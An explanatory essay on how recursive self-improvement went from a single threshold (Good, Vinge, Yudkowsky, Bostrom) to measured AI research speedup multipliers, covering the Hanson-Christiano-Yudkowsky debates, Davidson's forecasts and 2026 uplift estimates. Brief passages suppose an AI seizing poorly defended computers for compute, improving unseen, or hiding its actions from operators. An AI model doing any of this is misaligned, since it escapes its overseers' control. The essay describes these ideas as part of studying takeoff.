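# From a single self-improvement threshold to continuous AI research speedup multipliers

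## Self-improving AI as a single crossing

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then improve the next ones. In the strict sense, humans have no part in it. The British mathematician I. J. Good was writing about machines that program themselves as early as 1951, and for decades afterwards most people who took the idea seriously pictured a single crossing, an identifiable point at which machines would become able to improve themselves and after which everything would be different. Since about 2018, many forecasters have instead described how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help, and several AI companies have done the same since 2025.

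### How a company makes a new model

AI research here means all the work of making better AI models. It starts with an idea, such as a change to the structure of the network or a new mix of training text. Researchers turn the idea into code and try it on small models first, because these take less computing power to train. Many ideas fail at this stage. Those that work go into one large training run, in which thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. After some further training to make the model useful, the company tests what it can do, and researchers use the results to decide what to try next.

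Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its own Claude models, divides AI development into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding which ideas to pursue). AI can help with nearly all of it. When training jobs at the company started failing by the tens of thousands after a software upgrade, an engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation. Claude traced the failures to a little-known debugging setting in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days. But fixing bugs faster doesn't add chips, so a training run that needs a data center for a month still needs it for a month, unless someone finds a way to train with less computing power.

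Algorithmic progress means finding ways to train models with less computation. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computation to train a model that scores 60% on some test. A year later, better methods let a new model reach 60% with only 25 units, so the algorithms have improved fourfold. The company has also bought more chips and can now use 300 units. Its effective compute is the computation it uses multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, or 300 × 4 = 1,200 units, twelve times what it had the year before. A model trained with the new methods on 300 units should perform about as well as one trained with the old methods on 1,200. The fourfold figure is an estimate, since a new method may help more on one test than another, or more in large models than in small ones. AI that assists researchers mostly affects the gain from better algorithms, while the growth in computation depends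 on money, chip factories and electricity.

### Where four writers put the line

Good changed his threshold over the years. In a 1951 review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, he put the threshold between a machine inferior to a man and one superior to him at the point where the machine "could do its own programming". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he put it at the point where a machine could design a better one, when an "explosion" would occur.

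The best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He also thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

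Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was better than everyone at designing machines but bad at poetry would start the same process, so an intelligence explosion could begin well before anyone had built an ultraintelligent machine. Good also thought the gap between human-level and ultraintelligent machines was narrow, and that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. This was a guess, and much of the explosion's predicted suddenness depends on it.

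In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vinge placed the crossing at the creation of anything with greater than human intelligence. He listed four ways to get there: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does so, an interface so intimate that its users count as superhuman, or biological improvement of the human mind. Progress would then go much faster and would include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a shorter time scale. Vinge called the event a singularity because existing models of the world would stop working at that point, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

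Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wrote about "seed AI", a program built to understand and rewrite itself, so that people need to build only the first version. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, would be very short. His condition for this was more specific than Good's or Vinge's, since it required the AI to do AI theory the way human researchers do. The AI would have to be able to rewrite the field's standard textbook, not just its own source code. It could then improve the methods it used to improve itself.

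Yudkowsky expected a loop of that kind either to peter out quickly or to "go FOOM". A gentle takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which seemed to him unlikely. He also described a cruder route. Piling more uranium onto a nuclear pile can take it from subcritical to supercritical without any change in how the atoms behave, and an AI that was improving slowly might get the same effect from a sudden windfall of computing power, for instance by taking over badly defended computers on the internet. (Whether AI research has a critical point of this sort depends on the mathematics of its returns.)

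In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated the speed of an AI system's improvement as design effort divided by the difficulty of making further gains. The crossover is the point beyond which the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than outside work does. Before the crossover, a gain in the system's ability barely changes the total effort, because people supply most of it. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that after the crossover each gain increases the effort behind the next one. Bostrom concluded that a takeoff lasting minutes to days, or months to years, was likelier than one lasting decades, but did not rule out the slow one.

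Whether a system passes the crossover depends partly on how much work people are still doing on it. A mediocre system could pass if its makers stopped working on it, and a brilliant one could fall short because ten thousand engineers were still improving it.

### Whether anyone would notice

Good offered no test for whether a machine had crossed the threshold. Checking it against all human intellectual activities would take a long time, and the machine could be designing its successors before examiners were half finished.

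Vinge listed symptoms that would show the singularity approaching. Automation would reach more and more high-level jobs, and radical ideas would spread faster (they had once taken decades to sink in, but by 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months). If no singularity was coming, hardware progress might instead level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. Even with these signs, the triggering event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", whom Vinge imagined protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters.

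Yudkowsky's condition comes closest to being testable, since one could give the system problems in AI theory and see how well it solves them. A commenter under the post pointed out that if nothing explosive happens until an AI can rewrite a textbook, the world might get years or decades of warning. But Yudkowsky had allowed that the AI might reach this ability partway through a cascade that had begun at a more primitive level, in which case it would pass the test too late to give that warning. He also thought no mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively, and he made only a qualitative forecast.

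Bostrom's crossover compares two amounts, but nobody had a unit for either. One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion complained that the chapter gave no quantitative sense of where the crossover lay, and that its arguments were too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies. That criticism of the measure seems right to me, though it leaves open whether the crossover could happen.

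Bostrom also described a system with two parts, a specialized one that does all the visible work and a general one that improves unseen. Measured performance stays flat until the general part overtakes the specialized one, then rises sharply, so someone watching the performance curve would have no warning.

### Predicting a change and sounding an alarm

People used a threshold of this kind to predict that progress would behave differently past a certain point, and they expected to use it to decide when to act. These two uses are easy to confuse when there is a single crossing, because one event seems to serve both.

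A prediction can be correct even if nobody notices when it comes true, but an alarm is useful only if somebody notices it in time and knows what to do next. The underlying process doesn't have to change at the point where the alarm is set. A legal blood-alcohol limit of 0.08%, for example, is useful even though nothing special happens in a driver's body at that number.

The four crossings work badly as alarms, and the people who proposed them mostly knew it. Good's machine has to be docile when it arrives, so people have to make it docile beforehand. Vinge thought that even governments "in deadly fear" of the singularity would fail to stop it, but that people could influence the initial conditions. In Bostrom's fastest scenario, the outcome depends entirely on preparations that people have already made. The crossing was a deadline after which acting would no longer help. That is a good reason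 to start early, but it doesn't help anyone decide how early.

They are harder to judge as predictions. Vinge and Yudkowsky both relied on an analogy with human evolution, which Yudkowsky admitted was only a light suggestion, and neither had data on how quickly improvements to AI get harder to find. The economist Robin Hanson, arguing with Yudkowsky in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), pointed out that each factor in a loop can encourage the next without growth accelerating. So finding a loop doesn't establish that there will be an explosion unless one also knows that the loop is strong enough.

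### Four cases near the line

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys several types of self-improving software. The most modest is a compiler, the program that translates code written by people into instructions a chip can run. An optimizing compiler that compiles its own source code produces a faster compiler. When the faster compiler compiles the same source code, it produces the same program again, only sooner. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky compared this to buying a single bond and spending the interest, which raises income once and no further. Compilers are also a problem for Good's 1951 condition. Programmers of the 1950s called early compilers "automatic programming", so on a loose reading machines were doing their own programming within a few years, and no explosion followed.

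Automated architecture search goes a step further. A program generates many neural network designs, trains each one briefly, keeps those that score best and tries variations on them. The best design may outperform any that people have designed by hand, and in that sense a machine has designed a better machine. But people chose the building blocks and how to score the designs, and a network that is better at recognizing photographs is no better at searching for network designs.

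A model could also write most of its successor's code while people direct the work. Anthropic was roughly in this position in May 2026, when Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Some work there had gone beyond coding. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment, and closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

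The last case is a model that runs the whole process alone. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Full autonomy would not guarantee rapid improvement. A system that needed no people could still take five years to produce a slightly better successor, which would not be an intelligence explosion. Anthropic expects the pace of fully autonomous development to depend on how much computation is available and how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

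The table compares these cases with the conditions. Its last two rows cover two uses of "recursive self-improvement" from 2026. Anthropic uses the term strictly, while the Axios article uses it more loosely, to include AI that helps speed up AI research.

| Condition | Compiler that compiles itself | Architecture search | Model writing most code under direction | Model running everything alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
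| Good, 1965: far surpasses people at every intellectual activity | No | No | No | Only if it excels at everything else too |
| Vinge: greater than human intelligence | No | No | Perhaps, if person and model count as one | Only if it is smarter than people |
| Yudkowsky: does AI theory as researchers do | No | No | In part | Probably |
| Bostrom: own work outweighs outside work | Only during one pass | Only during the search | Depends how one counts | Yes |
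| Anthropic: designs and develops its successor fully autonomously | No | No | No | Yes |
| Axios: AI helps speed up AI research | No, a compiler is not AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The column for a model under human direction describes 2026, and sources disagree about how to classify it. Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet". OpenAI saw "early signs" of it in existing systems, in a statement quoted in DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), while other observers stressed that coding at an engineer's request is far from doing the whole job. By November, Linch's *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026) put the world in the "early-to-middle stages" of recursive self-improvement. Much of this disagreement is about words, since all of them could accept that AI was doing a large share of the work and that people were still directing it.

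Strict definitions of self-improving AI don't distinguish between AI that does a tenth of the work and AI that does 99% of it, while loose ones include almost anything. In 2008, Yudkowsky was already arguing against the claim that progress in computer chips was recursive because chip engineers used computers.

The crossover also has trouble with partial automation, even though it is defined by shares of the work, because those shares depend on how they are measured. Suppose a researcher finishes four experiments a week with the help of models and one without, and the models finish none on their own because nobody has told them what to look for. Removing the models would lose three of the four experiments and removing the researcher would lose all four, so by this measure the models contribute 75% and the researcher 100%. Counting lines of code would give different shares. Knowing who does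 most of the work also doesn't reliably show how fast the work goes. Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, human review of the code became a new bottleneck.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky responded to the chip example by asking how much the pace of chip progress would change if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, or had sealed computers from 2018 that revealed none of the later technology. He guessed that a doubling would take nineteen months with the older computers and seventeen with the newer ones, instead of eighteen. A commenter objected that modern chips need simulations that 1998 hardware could not run, so the nineteen-month guess may be too low. Yudkowsky meant to show that the effect of better computers on chip progress was too weak to count as strong recursion. But his thought experiment also gives a way to measure that effect in months, and one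 can ask the same question about an AI company at any stage of automation, namely how much more slowly its research would go if its staff lost their models.

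## The case for a gradual speedup

During their 2008 debate, Hanson commented on Yudkowsky's post *Recursion, Magic*, asking whether an office worker with modern computer tools was really only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at making better computer tools. One can also ask how the amount that tools help toolmakers changes over time.

The argument that came out of this debate is that AI's contribution to AI research will increase gradually. Technology gets better through many small improvements, so a slightly worse version of any very capable AI system will exist first. It will be nearly as useful, and people will use it for AI research, among other things. By the time AI can do all of the research, it will have been doing a good part of it for a while. Yudkowsky has disputed almost every step of this argument.

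### Thousands of small insights

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the blog posts the two had written in their argument five years earlier. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that picks a set of tools, each of which helps people improve the next (A helps improve B, B helps C, and C helps A). It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that such loops exist and contribute to growth, but said they usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

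Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed the public the first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could ever get far ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, this one should have had a good chance. But its tools didn't make it radically more productive, even at improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of people who make and use them.

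Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak to count. He cared about how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and he thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the concept. An example Yudkowsky gave much later makes the difference clearer. An AI might be able to access its own source code and experiment on copies of itself, while people can do neither, and a better mouse doesn't change their brains.

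In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson restated the case in terms of economic history. Growth has sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Over the same few million years, dozens of other factors came and went without having that effect. An AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more factor, so it probably won't cause a fourth speedup unless there is a specific reason to think it is stronger than the others. Hanson called this a weak prior, which is fair given only three cases, and Yudkowsky thought he had such a reason.

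Hanson's history is better evidence about who gets ahead than about how fast progress speeds up. The gains from each transition spread more equally than those from the one before, which he attributed to better ways of sharing innovations. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's picture of a small project in a basement overtaking the world in a weekend, but much weaker evidence against a fast speedup at several large companies at once.

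### The slightly worse version

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took up the gradual side in an essay called "Takeoff speeds". Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short post introducing it, proposed a test. Takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. (The four years have to be over before the one year starts.)

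Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown at 3% or 4% a year, which doubles it in about twenty years, so even a "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. Suppose growth in successive years is 4%, 10%, 20%, 25%, 40% and 100%. Output more than doubles over the four years before the last one, so this takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 4%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 100%, output rises by only 36% over the same four years, and the takeoff is fast. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast one about a one in three chance.

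In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay on a chat server, after Yudkowsky had gone through it section by section. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse version comes first. An almost-critical nuclear pile existed before the first critical one in Chicago, though only an hour before. But he denied that the slightly worse version has nearly the same effect on the world. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have but far less than 10% of the impact, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had most of its ideas and did a tenth of its business.

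Christiano's essay had already addressed the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for skill with technology, so apes' usefulness could leap when some other trait changed a little. AI companies, however, are trying to make useful systems, and the qualities that engineers aim for tend to improve steadily. Yudkowsky replied that this explains away a counterexample without giving evidence for smoothness. He also thought the leap showed that, for minds in general, a small change in design can produce a very large gain in ability, whatever evolution was selecting for. He is right that the explanation isn't evidence for smoothness, but it does make the chimpanzees a weaker guide to what happens when thousands of engineers work directly on usefulness.

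Christiano's other reason was that if somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could almost certainly have raised half as much to train one that could merely transform it, and earned enormous profits in the meantime. This assumes that investors can tell which work will lead to the valuable system. Yudkowsky thought they usually can't, and that important prototypes tend to come from outside the main areas of investment, as the Wright brothers' airplane did. He also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which broke the trend in its field with fairly little new technology. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory enters a field of individual programmers, and would be less common in fields where companies were already spending heavily.

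The off-to-the-side prototype is still the main argument for a sudden takeoff. *Foom and Doom 1*, a later post, considers the possibility that an entirely new kind of AI makes language models irrelevant. A commenter replied that a new kind of AI would also have a clumsy early period, and that somebody with a much bigger cluster would probably train a system that could automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. That seems plausible if the new method works at all on a big cluster before it works well on a small one, though a year isn't much warning.

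### When the work is AI research

Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, arguing that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't behave this way, because a tiny, continuous change in the loop can make an enormous difference to its output. His example was a nuclear pile in which each generation of neutrons is either 0.999 or 1.001 times as large as the last. After 10,000 generations, the pile at 1.001 has about 22,000 times as many neutrons as it started with, while the pile at 0.999 has about 1/22,000 as many.

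The arithmetic is correct, but the speed depends on how long each generation lasts. A generation in a nuclear pile lasts a small fraction of a second. If each round of improvement to an AI system took a week, 10,000 rounds would take 192 years. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires very short rounds or a large gain from each. Whether AI would have either depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

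Christiano also argued that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. If it were already doubling its abilities every ten seconds, it would have overtaken them long before. And if some system could achieve runaway self-improvement in a day, an earlier one could probably have done it in a month, and would have got there first. On this view, the pace of progress when AI takes over research is close to the pace people had set, which can be measured beforehand. Christiano allowed one large exception, which is that if people refused to use AI for research, or couldn't, and then suddenly started, the accumulated ability would take effect all at once.

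Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised if a powerful prototype appeared before anyone had automated much AI research, because earlier systems might be no use for it or big companies might not adopt them. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large effect on the speed of coding well before anything drastic happened. They were discussing Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, which Christiano thought still wasn't useful. Five years later, models were writing most of the code at a leading AI company, and companies had adopted each version as it came. Christiano's forecast did well, but this wasn't a clean test, because Yudkowsky had said he wouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

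### How often technologies have jumped

Both sides kept producing examples, but examples alone don't show how common jumps are. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched historical records to try to find out. It measured each jump in years of ordinary progress. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and one invention raised it by 50, that was a jump of 25 years.

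Grace (2020) reported results for 37 technological trends in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Ten events each clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and Grace counted another five that added between ten and a hundred years. Large jumps do happen, so one can't be ruled out for AI on the grounds that technology never advances that way.

Jumps are probably rarer than fifteen events in 37 trends suggests. AI Impacts mostly investigated trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its results give only a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies (AI Impacts, 2015). *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* put the default chance of any particular large jump quite low. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) It reviewed the arguments that AGI would be an exception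 and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

That assessment leaves out the moments when a measure first rises from zero, which include several of Yudkowsky's favorite cases. The Wright brothers didn't have prototypes that flew 80% slower, and the early nuclear piles produced very little power. A survey that excludes such moments provides little evidence about whether AI will have one. But the speed of AI research isn't starting from zero, because people were already doing the research and AI now adds to their work. The low default chance therefore seems the better guide here, unless a new kind of system replaces this combination of people and AI.

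### From 20% to 100% of tasks

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, turned the gradual view into a forecast. He measured takeoff from the time AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the time it could do all of them. This measure doesn't require anyone to identify when an AI has crossed a self-improvement threshold.

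Davidson estimated how much more effective compute an AI would need to do every task than to do 20% of tasks, and then how quickly that gap would close. If, for example, the gap is a factor of 10,000 and effective compute grows tenfold a year, closing it takes four years. If AI helps with the research along the way, so that the four tenfold steps take 12, 9, 6 and 3 months, it takes two and a half years. Most of the time saved comes from the last two steps.

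*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives Davidson's probabilities for both the whole economy and AI research alone, assuming AGI arrives by 2100.

| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | Whole economy | AI research only |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | about 10% | no figure |
| Under 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Under 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Under 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

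Takeoff is slower when measured in AI research, even though that research drives it, because the measurement starts earlier. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so it would be able to do 20% of AI research before it could do 20% of all tasks.

The spread is very wide, and Davidson warned that the figure for under three months was especially shaky. His model can't settle the argument with Yudkowsky, because it assumes that more effective compute lets AI do more tasks, with no hidden threshold. It does estimate how fast a takeoff without such a threshold could be.

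### Continuous, slow and gradual

People in this debate often conflate three claims: that AI's abilities rise continuously, that they rise slowly, and that their effects on the world are gradual. *Technology forecasting and gradualism*, for instance, describes the gradualist story as having no huge jumps in AI and a world that already looks pretty crazy by the time AGI arrives, but either could be true without the other.

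A continuous rise can be extremely fast. Suppose AI has just doubled the speed of research, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that takes three, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. (Christiano used the first two of these intervals when arguing with Yudkowsky.) Research reaches four times its original speed after six months, eight times after nine months, and 64 times after a little under twelve. The speed never jumps, but all the doublings fit within a year. Real research would run into some limit first, perhaps a shortage of chips, but someone who measured the speed once a year could still miss the whole acceleration.

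*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares a gradual speedup to Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point on its face is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimeter away. Davidson's middle estimate is that AI will go from being able to do a fifth of human work, by value, to all of it in about three years, and become significantly superhuman within another year. That is gradual in the sense that each month resembles the last, but it may still be too fast for a legislature that needs four years to pass a law.

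A jump in AI ability can be slow to affect the wider world. Yudkowsky's example was AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Unlike its predecessor, it was good enough to start replacing other methods, but it had changed little in the wider world by 2021. People could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay after that was bureaucratic. Conversely, a small gain in ability can produce an abrupt change in behavior. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators may do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, while one that can hide everything might act at once.

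Christiano's doubling test mainly measures AI's effects, because world output depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what it can do. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until the world suddenly ended. Even if he is right about the economy, AI could still speed up AI research gradually, since an AI company can use a new model in its own research without waiting for the kind of regulatory approval that a new drug or house needs. World output could stay on trend for years while AI research went two or three times as fast, so output is a poor early indicator of a research speedup.

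### How much faster is research now?

The gradual view made the question of whether self-improvement has begun much less useful. In the forum discussion *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, one participant called it "more of a continuum" and asked how far out of the loop people would have to be for it to fully count. The answer depends partly on how one defines the term, but how much faster research goes is an empirical question, and the multiplier can rise over time, for example from 1.2 one year to 1.6 the next.

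Some of those who had argued for a single crossing also came to put less weight on it. In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger wrote that AI might do dramatic things before it improved itself much, and that the old argument had mainly been a way to show that AI could go far beyond human ability, whatever the route. A commenter disputed this history, noting that Yudkowsky's institute had once intended to build a self-improving AI itself. By 2026 the usual question was about pace. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, says in its note *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the reason to study the subject is to forecast whether AI progress, which had been rapid for five years, will accelerate.

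In 2021, Christiano predicted that AI would at some point make people and AI together twice as good at further AI progress. Yudkowsky asked whether it would count if a narrow program helped lay out a computer chip, and researchers using the chip then wrote a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said it would count only if the entire field moved twice as fast. Yudkowsky then asked about journal editors, who might work no faster than before. Christiano answered that he meant the field's overall output, including any real bottlenecks, so if some human gatekeeper held everything up, the doubling would never come and he would have been wrong.

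This is stricter than it may sound, because doubling the speed of coding or the number of papers wouldn't be enough. It also requires a way to measure progress, and Yudkowsky doubted that one existed, asking "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computation needed for a given task falls, or holding spending fixed and tracking how quickly the results improve. Yudkowsky said the first would be a cool thing to measure, though not obviously relevant to anything important.

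## What a speedup multiplier measures

Christiano's predicted doubling was for the whole field of AI research, but most figures people now quote measure something narrower. A company could truthfully say in the same month that its staff were writing eight times as much code and getting nearly three times as much research done, and that its algorithms were improving almost twice as fast. People call all three speedups, but converting one into another requires assumptions about how research works.

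| Quantity | What goes faster | Rough value if staff write 8 times as much code |
|---|---|---|
| Task speedup | One kind of work, such as coding | 8x |
| Researcher uplift | Everything a researcher does, taken together | 2.8x |
| Software progress multiplier | Improvement in algorithms | 1.8x |
| Overall progress multiplier | Improvement in AI capability, including the part that comes from more computing power | 1.5x |

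The last column is only an illustration. It assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time, that AI helps with nothing else, that AI doesn't change how much computing power they have for experiments, and that two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms.

Task speedups are the easiest to estimate and usually the largest. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of staff working with a coding agent and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated savings for the seven people ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, but these figures cover only the tasks they gave to the agent. Someone who does one hour of an eight-hour day's work ten times as fast finishes the whole day's work only about 13% faster.

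Researcher uplift measures speedup across all of an employee's work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a staff survey about a new Anthropic model, defines it through a company's choice between keeping its AI and giving up AI but having every employee work X times as fast at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking. The uplift is the value of X at which the company would find the two options equally good.

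The software progress multiplier measures results. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, call it the AI R&D progress multiplier and define it as the number of weeks of algorithmic progress without AI that would equal one week with it. This excludes growth in computing power. The overall progress multiplier includes that growth, and it is the closest of the four to what Christiano meant.

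### From tasks to researchers

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work instant. The other 20% takes as long as it ever did, so research goes at most 1/0.2 = 5 times as fast. If AI makes 95% of the work instant, the limit is 20 times. The last few tasks therefore matter a great deal, since going from 80% to 95% quadruples the limit. And if coding is half of the work and AI makes it 8 times as fast, the formula gives 1.78. Even instant coding would give only 2.

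Amdahl's law assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions, which they don't. Take a 40-hour week with 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of everything else. If coding becomes 8 times as fast, the same work takes 22.5 hours, a speedup of 1.78. But if the researcher still codes for 20 hours and writes 8 times as much, the new week's work would take 160 + 20 = 180 hours by hand, which suggests a speedup of 4.5. The uplift is probably between 1.78, which would be right if the extra code had no value, and 4.5, which would be right if every extra line were worth the hours it would take to write by hand.

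Economists handle this with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. The simplest common one is Cobb-Douglas:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. If β is one half, eight times the code gives 8^0.5 = 2.83 times the research. Each further doubling of code increases research by 41%, with no upper limit.

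Whether there should be a limit depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. A researcher with a promising idea might think hard about which of twenty versions to test, or have an AI code all twenty and see which works. In that case code replaces thought. But no amount of code will decide what question to study. A more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), has a number σ for how easily the replacement works. If AI makes an hour of coding *g* times as productive, and researchers divide their time as well as possible, then

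uplift = [β × *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ = 0, no task can substitute for another, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, it becomes Cobb-Douglas. If coding is 8 times as fast and β is one half, the overall uplift is 1.78 for σ = 0, 2.83 for σ = 1 and 4.5 for σ = 2. So even a perfectly measured task speedup leaves the uplift uncertain by more than a factor of two if σ is unknown.

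Kokotajlo and Lifland also object to using Amdahl's law as a ceiling. If an AI were brilliant at choosing experiments but useless at carrying them out, and carrying them out took half of everyone's time, Amdahl's law would allow at most a doubling of the company's progress. But if the AI picked experiments that were each worth three times as much, progress could triple even if nobody carried them out any faster. Amdahl's law measures the time needed for a fixed list of tasks, whereas a better researcher would choose different tasks. The same reasoning is behind their guess that coding 100 times as fast would make algorithms improve about 5 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, that would require coding to be about 80% of the work. They assumed a smaller share, but also that faster coding improves the rest of the process, for example by catching bugs before an experiment wastes a week of computing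 time.

### Eight times the code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the researcher uplift this implied. He set β at one half, roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, and assumed that AI gave no help outside coding. With these assumptions, Cobb-Douglas gives the 2.83 above.

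He also tried other values of σ, and the result barely changed. The second column of the table shows the CES formula's result for a coding speedup of 8, and the other columns show Kwa's results for an eightfold rise in code output.

| σ | Uplift if coding is 8x as fast per hour | Uplift if code output rises 8x | Coding speedup this implies | Share of time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8x | Impossible | None is enough | None fits |
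| 0.5 | 2.2x | 2.75x | 23x | 17% |
| 1 | 2.8x | 2.83x | 8x | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5x | 2.91x | 4.8x | 83% |
| 3 | 5.7x | 3.07x | 4.2x | 95% |

Code output is more informative than coding speed because it also reflects how people chose to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend fewer hours coding, so an eightfold rise in output means that coding sped up by much more than eightfold. If code is a good substitute, they will code nearly all day, and a much smaller speedup is enough. The effects of the larger speedup and the poorer substitution nearly cancel, but only because 8 happens to be close to *e*², or about 7.4. They would cancel less well for a company whose code output had risen thirtyfold.

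The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa held fixed though he said he was quite unsure of it. Cobb-Douglas gives an uplift of 4.3 if coding took 70% of researchers' time before AI, exactly 2 if it took a third, and less than 2 if it took less than a third.

People can reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the row for σ = 0. If coding and other work can't replace each other at all, both the uplift and the useful amount of code can at most double. Kwa took the eightfold rise as evidence against this and argued that σ is probably at least 0.5. That follows if researchers write code only when it advances their research. But someone already convinced that code can't replace thinking could conclude from the same figure that most of the new code was a waste of time.

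There are good reasons to suspect that some of the extra code is waste. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an early-2025 METR trial, the ten developers who had worked both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they were allowed to use it. If the true factor is 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4, and Kwa's estimate falls to about 2. People also write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing a diagram of a project's dependencies, and some may do it because it's fun. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa, and one suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5x. Under Cobb-Douglas, that gives an uplift of about 1.6.

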